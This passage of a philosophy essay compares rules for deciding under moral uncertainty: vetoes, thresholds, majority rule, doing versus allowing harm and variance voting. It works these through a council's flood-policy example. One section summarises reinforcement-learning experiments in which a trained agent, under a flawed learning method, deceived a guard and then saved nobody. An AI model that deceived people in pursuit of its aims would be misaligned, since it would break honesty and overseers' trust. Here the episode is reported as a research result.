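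His example, which Econlib retells, concerns two men and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Mr Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Mr Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If Prude may choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, then nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. If Lewd may make the same choice for himself, then Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so each of the three outcomes ranks below another.

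The flood example contains the same cycle. Suppose the council has no credence in Priority and is choosing only among Q, R and S (abolishing compulsory purchase). It follows Liberty when choosing between Q and S, Welfare when choosing between R and S, and both theories whenever they agree. S then beats Q because it scores 9 under Liberty while Q scores −1. Q beats R under both theories. R beats S because it scores −3 under Welfare while S scores −6. If the council dropped the requirement to follow both theories when they agree, it would choose R, although Q scores eight points more under Welfare and five more under Liberty.

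Some replies to Sen discount preferences about other people's private lives, or apply the unanimity principle only to the choice of a general code of rights. Discounting such preferences helps little with moral theories, since most of them have implications for everyone's conduct. Theories also describe the same act differently, for instance as a rescue or an eviction. This doesn't seem to avoid the problem, since Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has extended Sen's theorem to people who describe and understand the options differently.

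### Whether any law could pass

Public reason liberals give every reasonable person a hypothetical veto over laws, so they face many more than thirty possible objectors. Shadd (2016), in *Why Nothing Is Justified by Justificatory Liberalism*, argues that no law would pass their test. He imagines an objector inspired by the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin. By the usual criteria, a reasonable person is willing to cooperate with others on fair terms and accepts that reasonable people will continue to disagree about how to live. The Bakuninist meets both criteria, but he believes that a centralised state concentrates power in a minority of officials and experts, and wants a free federation of communes instead. He would reject even a minimal state that did little more than keep the peace. Since one reasonable objection is enough to block a law, no legal coercion would be legitimate.

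For Shadd, it is enough that a reasonable person could hold this view, even if no one does. The number of vetoes then depends on how many reasonable outlooks are possible, which has no obvious limit.

The most direct reply is to narrow the definition of "reasonable" until it excludes the Bakuninist. Shadd objects that this assumes the conclusion the theory is supposed to establish, makes the theory less useful for dealing with the disagreements real societies have, and turns it from an impartial way to decide between moral outlooks into one more outlook. Barrett and Schmidt add that if only people who accept the correct moral theory count as reasonable, public justification reduces to that theory.

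This reply is even harder for a single decision-maker to use. The council can't believe that Liberty has a 24% chance of being true and also dismiss it as unreasonable. It could dismiss only theories that it considers very unlikely, which amounts to setting a minimum credence.

The Bakuninist would still object if the rule required only that everyone consider a law better than nothing, because he prefers having no state to having a minimal one. This test always leaves the status quo available, but the survival formula still applies to every other option. If each of ten theories has an independent 20% chance of rating each proposal below the status quo, at least one of ten proposals passes 68% of the time. With thirty theories, the council keeps the status quo about 99% of the time.

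Public reason liberals can also apply the test to fewer things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, Rawls applied it to constitutional essentials and basic questions of justice, while Jonathan Quong and Gerald Gaus apply it to laws. A narrower scope leaves fewer occasions for a veto but does not answer the Bakuninist, who objects to the constitution itself. Some also require an objection to be intelligible, meaning that others can see it as justified by the objector's own standards. This excludes outbursts and irrational demands, but not the objections of a coherent anarchist or a supporter of Liberty.

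### Credence thresholds

A council can limit the number of vetoes by giving them only to theories that meet a minimum credence. At most ten theories can each have a credence of 10% or more, so with ten options and a q of 20%, the chance that at least one option survives is at least 68%. A threshold of 20% allows at most five theories and raises that chance to at least 98%. Either threshold also denies a veto to the theory that damming a river is sacrilege, in which the council had only 1% credence.

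The problem with a threshold is that its result, like that of My Favourite Theory, depends on how the council counts theories. With a threshold of 10%, Liberty can block the dam if it is counted as one theory with 24%, but not if it is split into three versions with 8% each.

The council can avoid this by adding up the credence of all the theories that object to an option, but paralysis then becomes possible again. If any negative score is an objection and the blocking threshold is 20%, all five options fall, since P and Q each face 24% opposition and the other three face 76%. If the threshold is 25%, P and Q survive, and the council can choose the dam, which has the higher expected choiceworthiness.

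Thresholds also let tiny changes in belief determine whether an option is allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decisions under uncertainty includes continuity among the axioms of expected utility theory. If an option is impermissible, it should remain so when the probabilities change very slightly. A veto that starts at exactly 10% credence violates the moral-uncertainty counterpart of this axiom, because the dam is forbidden at 10% but may be permissible at 9.99%. Laws often draw such lines, such as a minimum driving age, because judging every case separately would be impractical, but a single decision-maker who has already assigned credences has less need of them.

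### Vetoes only for grave wrongs

The council can also let every theory keep its veto but allow it only against grave wrongs. In the flood example, a cut-off of −5 leaves Q and N, and Q has the higher expected choiceworthiness. The number of vetoes falls from eight to three, so q in the survival formula falls from 53% to 20%. This raises the chance that at least one of five options survives three theories from 41% to 97%.

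The more theories there are, the stricter the definition of a grave wrong has to be. To have a 90% chance that one of ten options survives, the council can allow each theory to forbid at most the following share of options:

| Theories | Largest share each can forbid |
|---|---|
| 3 | 41% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 20 | 8% |
| 30 | 5% |

For everyday decisions, even 5% may be too high, since few moral theories imply that one ordinary option in twenty is gravely wrong. But people tend to deliberate at length when something serious is at stake on each side, so the options in hard cases are more likely than usual to be vetoed. This repair is therefore least reliable in the cases where vetoes matter most.

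Three theories are enough to block every option. Suppose a severe storm is on its way and the buy-outs (Q) would take too long. Doing nothing (N) now scores −8 under Priority, because the poorest families are likely to drown, so Priority blocks it. Liberty still blocks P and R, and Welfare still blocks S. The council has to override at least one of these vetoes. If it does so by maximising expected choiceworthiness, it chooses P and moves the families by force, so Liberty's veto protects them only while the council has an acceptable alternative.

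## Which option stands when nothing is agreed

When a committee fails to agree, the existing arrangement usually continues. The council does the same if it makes N, leaving things as they are, the default and lets each theory block any option that scores below N under that theory. Liberty then blocks Q, the voluntary buy-outs, because Q scores −1 under Liberty and N scores 0. N stands, although it scores negatively under Welfare and Priority, which together have 76% of the council's credence. Moving to Q would have gained seven points under Welfare and five under Priority, and lost one under Liberty.

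### The same vetoes with a different default

Suppose instead that one of the other options is already in place and each theory can block any change that would lower its score.

| Already in place | Which theories block the alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P: compulsory relocation | Welfare blocks all four | P stays |
| Q: voluntary buy-outs | Welfare blocks R, S and N; Liberty blocks P | Q stays |
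| R: compulsory levy | Priority blocks all four | R stays |
| S: abolishing compulsory purchase | Liberty blocks all four | S stays |
| N: leaving things as they are | Liberty blocks P, Q and R; Welfare blocks S | N stays |

The scores and vetoes are the same in every row, so the starting point alone determines the result. If the council has not yet adopted the relocation, Liberty's veto keeps families in their homes. If it has, Welfare's veto keeps the policy in place, and Liberty's veto cannot end it.

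Rae (1975) concluded that a universal right of consent is impossible, because when people disagree, somebody must live with a result they did not accept, even if the result is that nothing changes. He was arguing against Buchanan and Tullock, among others. Their case for unanimity in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their 1962 book, counts only the harm done by collective action, but the families who are flooded under N are harmed by the council's inaction.

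Some vetoes do not favour the status quo. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, a 2025 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, distinguishes the US Bill of Rights, which protects individuals' rights, from the Senate filibuster, which protects the interests of legislative minorities but arguably not their rights. A court can use a bill of rights to strike down a law already in force, but a filibuster can only stop a new one. A council that wanted to protect Liberty whatever the starting point would need a veto like the court's.

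Bargaining models also suggest that a veto helps whoever would do best if talks failed. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) models talks that can break down, leaving each player with a fixed amount. Under unanimity, players with a larger fixed amount get more from the deal. Under weaker rules, a larger amount can reduce what a player gets, presumably because the others can leave out anyone who would need a larger share to agree. Unanimity also rewards stubbornness. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models players who can declare in advance that they will reject any offer below some level. Under unanimity, the model always has an equilibrium in which the players waste some of the possible gains. Moral theories don't make such declarations, but the default can still be better by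 some theories' standards than by others'.

### McGann's case for majority rule

In *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, McGann (2004) argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other rule. Suppose eight voters each prefer outcomes closer to their own position, with three at one corner of a triangle, three at another and two at the third. If five votes are enough to pass a measure, any two groups can pass one together, so the group of two has as much bargaining power as either group of three.

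If a measure needs six votes, it passes only when both groups of three support it. They cannot agree to leave any point on the line between their corners, because every move away from it hurts at least one of them. The group of two loses all its influence, since blocking a measure takes three votes. If a measure needs seven votes, all three groups must agree, so nobody can change an outcome inside the triangle. The stricter rules help groups that are large enough to block a measure and satisfied with the current outcome.

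McGann's general proof lists, for each voter, the outcomes she could not overturn by joining with others. Any coalition large enough to overturn an outcome under a strict rule is also large enough under a weaker one. Making the rule stricter can therefore add outcomes to her list but not remove any, so the worst outcome on it either stays the same or gets worse. If she knows neither her future preferences nor the future status quo, and wants the worst possible outcome to be as good as it can be, she should choose a simple majority, the lowest requirement that still gives definite results.

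The next table applies this test to the council. It gives the lowest score each theory could end up with, first under unanimity and then under majority rule with two sets of credences.

| Rule | Welfare | Priority | Liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | −6 | −4 | −9 |
| Majority rule, credences 40–30–30 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Majority rule, credences 52–24–24 | 10 | 1 | −9 |

If the credences were 40–30–30, any two theories would make a majority. If P were in place, Priority and Liberty could replace it with Q, which no majority would overturn. All three theories would have a better guarantee than under unanimity. McGann relies on such shifting majorities to protect minorities. With the council's actual credences, no coalition without Welfare can remove P, so Liberty is no better protected than under unanimity.

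The test also leaves out prevention. A minority that cannot overturn an outcome once it is in place may still be able to stop its adoption, as Liberty can stop the dam if N is the default. McGann answers that people who write constitutions cannot know what the status quo will be. A law can stay the same while its effects change, because courts reinterpret it or technology advances, as happened to privacy law when computers spread. The council does know its starting point, but if building upstream makes the floods twice as bad, N will become a much worse outcome, and Liberty will still be able to use its veto to keep it in place.

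A supermajority rule can even make a minority defend an arrangement it dislikes. Suppose Q is unavailable, R is in place and any change needs 75% of the credence. N scores higher than R under Welfare and Liberty, which together have 76%, so their representatives could replace R with N. But the representatives of Welfare and Priority could then replace N with P, and no coalition could remove P. If Liberty's representative looked ahead, they would refuse to move from R, which scores −6 under Liberty, to N, which scores 0, because P would follow and scores −9. McGann discusses a similar case, in which voters block a change they want because they fear what it would lead to.

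### Irreversible decisions and delay

Defenders of the default can reply that waiting is easier to reverse than acting. The council can still build a dam next year if it does nothing now, but once the valley is under water it cannot return the families who lived there. Waiting also gives the council time to learn.

The value of learning is easy to estimate in the flood example. If the council knew which theory was true, it would choose P, R or S, with an expected score of

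0.52 × 10 + 0.24 × 8 + 0.24 × 9 = 9.28.

Acting now on the plain average gives 3.28, so finding the truth would be worth 6 points. If a year's delay brings a 5% chance of finding it, the delay is worth 0.3 points. The council should wait if another year of flooding would do less than 0.3 points of harm. This calculation treats today's choice as permanent, so it supports delaying the dam more than delaying the buy-outs, which the council could stop after the first few houses.

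This reply does not favour inaction in general. Drowning is as irreversible as eviction, and a duty of rescue usually has a deadline. In the storm case from the previous section, waiting removes options, because nobody can evacuate the families after the water arrives. Waiting also fails to keep options open if every theory can veto change. The council will face the same objections next year and keep N again unless its credences or scores change a good deal.

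### Doing harm and allowing it

A more principled defence of the default rests on the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Philippa Foot described a driver who can save five people from the tide only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the driver must let the five die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives Warren Quinn's explanation that people's right not to be interfered with is stronger than their right to be helped. Quinn argued that if others were allowed to injure someone whenever they stood to gain more than that person lost, the person's body would not really be their own. On this view, moving families by force needs a stronger justification than leaving them to be flooded, and a rule that favours N reflects that difference.

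But the scores may already include this distinction. MacAskill and Mogensen rank outcomes by everything that matters morally, including whether the agent broke a promise or intended a harm. Liberty's scores of −9 for P and 0 for N can express the same distinction. If the council also makes N the default, it counts the distinction twice and applies it to Welfare, a consequentialist theory that gives it no weight.

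Someone who draws a strong distinction between doing and allowing harm need not prefer N to every alternative. Suppose the council multiplies the harm that P (the dam) and Q (the buy-outs) do under Liberty by some factor and leaves the harm from inaction unchanged. N ranks above P once the factor exceeds about 3.3, but above Q only once it exceeds about 20. Someone could therefore treat doing harm as ten times worse than allowing it and still choose Q over N.

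Theories that include a duty of rescue are a harder test. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with one who plans to kill his cousin but finds him already drowning and watches. Many people see no moral difference between the two, and few philosophers who do see one think the second man did nothing wrong. Suppose the council had some credence in a theory on which leaving people to drown is as bad as drowning them, and which gave N a score of −9. N would then be as bad under this theory as P is under Liberty. But if the council lets theories veto only changes, Liberty can stop the dam with 24% credence, while the rescue theory cannot remove N however much credence it has, as long as Liberty keeps its veto.

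It can also be unclear whether leaving things alone does harm or only allows it. Jonathan Bennett imagined a person who is sitting on someone's chest and will suffocate them by staying still. If the council's own embankment sends floodwater into the town, keeping it there looks more like Bennett's case than like failing to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who poisoned a teapot that morning and must now choose between warning the victim and saving five other people from drowning. Intuitively, she must warn the victim, even though staying silent would only allow a death. A council that encouraged people to build on the flood plain may have a similar duty to the families living there.

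Taken far enough, the preference for inaction would rule out ordinary life. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) point out that a drive to the supermarket can slightly delay other people, and a difference of milliseconds can change which child a couple conceives. Some of the people who exist as a result will cause fatal accidents, and others will prevent them. They compare the drive to shaking a box of magic dice for a dollar, where a low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone. If doing harm counts for more than doing good, one should leave the dice alone and, by the same reasoning, do as little as possible.

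Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) explain in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* that the unforeseeable benefits do not cancel out the harms, because doing good has no special weight of its own. MacAskill and Mogensen support this with a case in which you can use the only vial of a drug to save one person or let someone else use it to save five. You should let the five be saved, so it does not matter much whether you do the saving yourself.

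Charlotte Unruh has a better reply. She argues that doing harm is harder to justify only if the act raises somebody's risk beforehand. The drive to the supermarket presumably does not raise anyone's overall risk through its distant effects, whereas forced relocation clearly threatens particular families. The council could then give Liberty's objection to the dam extra weight without avoiding all action. MacAskill and Mogensen reject a related defence based on everyone's prospects, preferring to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, this response relies on the claim that causing both harms and benefits can be at least as good as doing nothing. Someone who accepts that claim cannot assume that N is the safe choice.

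### Choosing after a total veto

If any negative score blocks an option, all five are blocked, and the council needs another rule to make a choice. The simplest rule is to keep the status quo, N. This requires no further calculation, but it selects an option that was itself blocked. Using N as the disagreement point in bargaining raises the same problem.

N loses this privilege if a theory can veto it like any other option. Unlimited vetoes would then recreate the deadlock, but limited vetoes avoid it. In the proportional veto core, for example, Welfare and Priority together remove N, and Q survives.

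A council that has already used absolute vetoes could instead choose the option with the least credence against it. Counting every theory that gives an option a negative score produces these figures:

| Option | Credence against it | Objections weighted by severity |
|---|---|---|
| P: compulsory relocation | 24% | 2.16 |
| Q: voluntary buy-outs | 24% | 0.24 |
| R: compulsory levy | 76% | 3.00 |
| S: abolishing compulsory purchase | 76% | 4.08 |
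| N: leaving things as they are | 76% | 1.76 |

P and Q tie because the rule treats Liberty's −9 and −1 alike. If negative scores mark impermissible acts, the rule is My Favourite Option, which *Moral Uncertainty* rejects for the same reason. A trivial objection can also break the tie. If the council moved one point of credence from Welfare to a theory on which the dam is acceptable but the buy-outs are very slightly wasteful, Q would have 25% against it and P would win.

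The last column multiplies each negative score by the theory's credence and ignores positive scores. This method selects Q and ranks N ahead of P. But it would rank an option that scored 0 under all three theories above Q, even though Q scores 5 under Welfare.

The council could also relax the standard of objection until some option survives. At first any negative score would block an option, then only scores below −1, then only scores below −2, and so on. Q returns at the first relaxation. This procedure always selects the option whose lowest score is highest, so it is equivalent to maximin and ignores credence in the same way.

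The council can also relax the standard using rankings alone. It lists each theory's favourite option, then adds each theory's second choice, and continues until one option is on every list. The favourites are P, R and S, the second choices are Q, Q and N, and the third choices are N, P and Q, so Q is then on all three lists. de Clippel and Eliaz (2009) study this procedure, also called fallback bargaining, for a single person with conflicting criteria. With two criteria, the process ends about halfway down the rankings at the latest, because two lists that each contain more than half of the options must overlap. With three theories, it can reach the bottom of the rankings, for instance if there are three options and each is last under a different theory.

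Most of these rules favour Q when it is available. They differ much more in the storm case, where the buy-outs would take too long and N scores −8 under Priority.

| Rule after a total veto | Flood example | Storm case |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | N | N |
| Least credence against, counting any negative score | P or Q | P |
| Relax the cut-off on scores | Q | R or S |
| Move down the rankings together | Q | R |
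| Highest expected choiceworthiness | P | P |

Keeping the status quo leaves the poorest families in the path of the storm. Moving down the rankings leads to the levy, which has an expected choiceworthiness of −1.08, compared with 3.28 for the relocation. Overriding objections when the stakes are high enough, as Barrett and Schmidt recommend for laws, would probably lead the council to relocate the families. The least-credence rule also selects the relocation, but only if it counts every negative score. If it counts only scores of −5 or worse, the relocation, the levy and doing nothing tie at 24%.

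## Whether the strength of an objection can be measured and trusted

Weighing Liberty's objection against the good the dam would do assumes that a −9 under Liberty is as bad as a −9 under Welfare. Penalties rely on this assumption because they add up transformed scores from different theories, whereas a proportional veto uses only the order in which each theory ranks the options.

### Multiplying one theory's scores

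Multiplying all of a theory's scores by the same positive number doesn't change its ranking of options, or of gambles between them, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two rises in temperature is larger. If Liberty's scores represent only these rankings, the council could just as well give P, the compulsory relocation, a score of −18 instead of −9, as long as it doubled Liberty's other scores too.

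Suppose the council multiplies every score under Liberty by k. The expected choiceworthiness of the three leading options is then:

- P, compulsory relocation: 5.44 − 2.16k
- Q, voluntary buy-outs: 3.08 − 0.24k
- S, abolishing compulsory purchase: −4.08 + 2.16k

Q overtakes P when k is about 1.2, and S, Liberty's favourite option, overtakes Q at about 3. Under the squared penalty, Q overtakes P at about 0.35, N (the status quo) overtakes Q at about 5.5, and S overtakes N at about 8.5.

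| k | Expected choiceworthiness | Squared penalty | Proportional veto core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | P | P | Q |
| 1 | P | Q | Q |
| 2 | Q | Q | Q |
| 4 | S | Q | Q |
| 7 | S | N | Q |
| 10 | S | S | Q |

The squared penalty selects N at some values of k because squaring turns Liberty's mild objection to Q into a severe one. At k = 5.5, Liberty's score of −1 for Q becomes −5.5, and its square is about 30. Still, the squared penalty selects Q across a much wider range of k than the plain average does, so a council that knew only roughly how the theories compare could be fairly confident in Q.

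Some vetoes also depend on how the theories' scores are scaled. If the council blocks any option that scores −5 or worse under any theory, halving Liberty's scores would allow the dam, and multiplying them by five would block the buy-outs. To avoid this, the council has to set each theory's veto threshold in that theory's own terms, for instance by asking which acts are gravely wrong if Liberty is true.

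### Whether theories share a unit

The difficulty may extend beyond Liberty to Welfare and Priority, even though both are about how well people's lives go. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the views that Welfare and Priority represent, may have no common unit. Prioritarianism could be utilitarianism with extra concern for the worse off, or utilitarianism with less concern for the better off. Both descriptions fit its rankings equally well, but they put its scores on different scales.

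Prioritarianism and utilitarianism both imply that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one, so perhaps saving one person could be the unit for comparing them. The book tests this with Annie and Betty, who will each live nine more years if they receive a drug. It assumes that the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length. If each woman has lived 16 years, saving one of them is worth √25 − √16 = 1 under prioritarianism and 9 under utilitarianism. If each has lived 64 years, saving one is worth about 0.54 under prioritarianism and still 9 under utilitarianism. One prioritarian point therefore equals 9 utilitarian points in the first case and about 16.5 in the second (which the book rounds to 18), so the shared judgement doesn't fix a single exchange rate.

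MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think some theories can be compared, and recommend the plain average for those. The example of Annie and Betty shows only that one natural method fails, but anyone who wants to use a penalty still has to find a method that works.

### What a ranking leaves out

Using rankings alone avoids the problem, but a ranking doesn't show how strong an objection is. Suppose Liberty's scores for R (the compulsory levy) and P were −1.1 and −1.2 instead of −6 and −9. P would still rank last under Liberty, so the veto core would still contain only Q. The council would give up 2.31 points of expected choiceworthiness to avoid an option that was only 0.2 points worse than Q under Liberty. Conversely, if the council had only 20% credence in Liberty, the core would include the dam even if it were as bad as mass murder under Liberty.

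The Borda rule has the same defect. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, a person has 50% credence in each of two theories. The first gives options A, B and C scores of 10, 9 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 90 and 100. B is nearly the best option under both theories, but all three options tie on Borda points.

The gaps within each theory are enough to identify B as the compromise, without any assumption about how the two scales compare. Several philosophers have therefore tried to rescale each theory's scores before averaging them, so that the average reflects the gaps but not the original units.

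### Range and variance

Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad. He compared this to giving all voters an equal vote however strongly they feel. In the flood example, the worst option under each theory gets 0 and the best gets 1. P then beats Q by 0.62 to 0.58, whatever the value of k.

Lockhart's rule is too generous to theories that sort acts into two groups. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scores run from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony up to saving 10 billion lives. If we treat these theories as a council that uses Lockhart's rule over all possible decisions, her lie is as bad on the first theory as forcing 10 billion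 people to live in agony is on the second. Under this rule, she should let her family die, even if her credence in the absolute prohibition is only 0.000001%.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer variance voting, which rescales scores so that every theory has the same variance. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. A theory with nearly all its scores at two extremes has a large variance for its range, so rescaling shrinks the gap between the extremes. A theory with a few extreme scores and many moderate ones has a wider range after rescaling.

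They offer two arguments that this gives equally credible theories an equal say, both based on proofs by Owen Cotton-Barratt. The first treats a theory's scores as coordinates. With two options, each theory is a point on a plane, and theories that score both options equally lie on the diagonal. Theories on the diagonal can't affect the choice, so a theory's distance from it measures that theory's influence. For any fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Equal influence in this sense therefore requires equal variance.

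The second argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose nobody yet knows how a person will divide her credence among theories. A tiny increase in her credence in one theory might change her decision, and the change would be an improvement by that theory's standards. Variance voting is the only way of rescaling scores that makes the expected improvement the same for every theory.

In the flood example, variance voting still selects P. As with Lockhart's rule, the council can't change the decision by multiplying Liberty's scores, but variance voting doesn't protect the families.

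### Objections to an equal say

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli points out that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. If a decision matters little according to a theory, he sees no reason to pretend that it matters more. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord agree when the theories' stakes can be compared. But when theories have no common unit, they think it makes no sense to call one theory's stakes higher, and any exchange rate would favour one side.

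Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, while average utilitarianism divides that total by the number of people. If the stakes are set equal under both theories in a world with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism will dominate nearly every real decision about population, because it multiplies the stakes by billions. If they are set equal in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism will dominate instead. Giving the two theories equal variance avoids choosing between these starting points.

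The variance, however, depends on the list of options. Suppose someone proposes switching off the town's flood pumps, which scores −30 under Welfare and Priority and −2 under Liberty. N is better under all three theories, so the council would never switch off the pumps. But the proposal more than doubles the standard deviations under Welfare and Priority, so rescaling shrinks the gaps between the other options under those two theories. Q now beats P by about 0.20 to 0.05.

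Splitting an option into several versions can also change the variance. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord respond by giving every option a size, or measure, with the sizes adding up to 1. The versions of a split option share its size, so splitting doesn't affect the variance. Sizes also repair the Borda rule and give the council a way to limit the effect of the pumps. If the pump option has 1% of the total size instead of a sixth, and the others share the rest equally, P wins again. But someone has to justify the 1%, and the theories don't provide sizes.

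Another difficulty is deciding whether to equalise the variance within each decision or across many. In the earlier example, seizing a garden for a footpath scored 1 under Welfare and −6 under Liberty. If the council equalises the variance within this decision alone, the two gaps become the same size, as they always do with only two options, so variance voting becomes a vote by credence. Welfare wins by 52 to 24, and the council seizes the garden. If the council instead averages each theory's variance over the garden and the dam, the garden remains a minor matter under Welfare, and the council leaves it alone but still builds the dam.

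MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively prefer to consider only the options in the decision at hand, because nobody can work out how an option compares with every conceivable alternative. The garden example is a good reason to resist this, because Liberty loses there for the same reason it lost under majority rule.

### Learning agents and trolley problems

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) turned variance voting into a method for training artificial agents and compared it with a system of vote budgets. The agents learned by trial and error in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In the simplest task, a trolley is heading towards a group of one to ten people, and the agent can divert it to hit one other person instead. The utilitarian score is minus the number of people harmed. The deontological score is −1 for diverting the trolley and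 0 for doing nothing.

The scale of the scores matters a great deal in this task. With 50% credence in each theory, an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness diverts the trolley if more than two people are on the track. If every deontological score is ten times larger, the threshold rises to eleven, so the agent never diverts it. Under variance voting, the agent made the same decisions with either set of scores. It also diverted the trolley more readily when more lives were at stake, because Ecoffet and Lehman averaged the variance over all the situations the agent met.

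In Nash voting, the system of vote budgets, a separately trained program represented each theory. Each program could cast votes for or against the available actions from a fixed budget, and the agent weighted the votes by credence. On a single dilemma, the theory with more credence always determined the action, however many people were on the track, because neither program could benefit from saving votes. When the agent faced two dilemmas in a row and the stakes of the second were unknown, the programs saved some votes if the first had low stakes.

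Nash voting also missed compromises. In another task, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Pushing scored −1 under utilitarianism and −4 under deontology, while diverting scored −2 under utilitarianism and −1 under deontology. Apart from small artefacts, the agent never diverted the trolley under Nash voting. Under variance voting, it did so when its credences in the two theories were fairly close, and more often as the number of people on the main track rose.

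However, irrelevant options could change the outcome of variance voting. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never chose this action, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. The flood pumps change the council's decision in the same way. The doomsday action did not affect Nash voting.

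One experiment shows that an agent can misjudge the strength of a theory's preference even when no theory misreports it. The agent had to deceive a guard before it could push a man to save others. With a common learning method, it estimated the utilitarian benefits of deceiving the guard as if the push would follow. But deontology often had enough votes to prevent the push, so the agent lied and saved nobody. Basing the estimates on what the agent would actually do next solved the problem.

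These experiments show how the methods behave in very simple cases, using scores the researchers chose. Each result comes from a single training run. Nash voting was often unstable, and when an experiment was unstable, Ecoffet and Lehman selected the result they thought best represented the equilibrium.

### Rankings of theories and credences that vary

Some later work avoids a common scale by ranking the theories. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planning method that gives some theories priority over others and needs a further mechanism for theories of equal rank. The council would choose P if it ranked Welfare first and S if it ranked Liberty first. Under such an ordering, even the slightest preference under a higher-ranked theory outweighs any harm under a lower one, however severe.

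In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) criticise a similar fixed ordering of values in work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise, but in another situation a promise might matter more than someone's welfare. Knoks and Slavkovik also doubt that moral reasons are just numbers that can always be added up. If they are right, a single score of −9 leaves out something about Liberty's objection, and rescaling the score could not restore it.

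Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, let credences vary with the circumstances and even between acts. A firefighting robot in a hospital under blockade can save either a store of insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right one. Saving the insulin may save more lives, but only if the blockade lasts, and the robot has too little time to predict this reliably. The robot starts with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. For the left room only, Szabo and Modgil multiply the utilitarian credence by 0.1 and rescale both credences to add to 100%, which gives 13% for utilitarianism and 87% for deontology.

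The left room scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, and the right room scores 0 and 3. The robot goes right, as it would have without the adjustment (by 1.2 to 0.6), but the adjustment can change the decision in closer cases. If the council thought the forecast of the dam's benefits was unreliable and cut its credence in Welfare by an eighth for P alone, Q would win.

Szabo and Modgil prove that this method can select an option that every theory ranks below another available option. In their example, the left room scores 1 under one theory and 4 under another, while the right room scores 0 and 3. The adjusted credences in the two theories are 60% and 40% for the left room but 13% and 87% for the right, so the right room wins with a weighted score of 2.61 to 2.2.

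They defend this result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within subgroups reverses when the subgroups are combined. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male applicants, although women had the higher admission rate in four of the six largest departments. The main reason was that more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. But Berkeley's departmental figures are a better guide than the university-wide figures to how departments treated women, which suggests trusting the theories' unanimous verdict over the total.

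The method also requires more comparability than the plain average, because when credences differ between acts, the theories must share a zero point as well as a unit. For example, subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores would leave the gap between them unchanged, but the left room would then win by 1 to 0. A simpler way to handle a doubtful forecast is to lower the act's expected benefit under Welfare and leave the credences unchanged.

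### People who exaggerate

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord say that a decision-maker who misstates what a theory implies deceives only herself. She may still do so, for instance by inflating Liberty's score for a dam she dislikes for other reasons. Agents built to compete on behalf of theories can also use deliberate tactics. Ecoffet and Lehman trained their Nash voting programs to win, and attributed the programs' failure to reach compromises partly to tactical voting. When they trained each program against an opponent whose aims varied, the agent sometimes chose the compromise.

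Human representatives have a reason to exaggerate. If three groups of residents reported the scores and the council averaged them, Liberty's supporters could get Q by inflating their scores by a quarter, or S by tripling them. If every group multiplied its scores by ten, the decision would be the same as if all were honest, but a group that stayed honest while the others exaggerated would lose influence.

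Rescaling makes this kind of exaggeration useless, but other kinds can still work. Under Lockhart's rule, Liberty's supporters could claim that Q scored 2 instead of −1, which would widen the reported gap between Q and P enough for Q to win. Under a rule that uses only rankings, they can't exaggerate the strength of an objection, though they could still misreport the order, as in voting by veto.

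### People who hold out for payment

An absolute veto removes the need to exaggerate but makes it profitable to hold out. Suppose a dam is worth 1,000 to a town and requires land from ten owners, each of whom would lose 20 by selling. If every owner has a veto and nine accept 20, the tenth can demand up to 820. If all ten demand 150, the total is 1,500 and the town abandons the dam, even though paying each owner 30 would have left everyone better off.

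Letting the project go ahead with nine consents out of ten prevents any single owner from holding out for more money. It also removes the protection of an owner who would not leave her home at any price, and the council cannot tell the two kinds of refusal apart.

A veto budget discourages bluffing because someone who vetoes a tolerable scheme may have no veto left to stop a terrible one. This works only if she expects to need the veto later. Vote budgets have the same limitation, as Nash voting showed in the single dilemmas.

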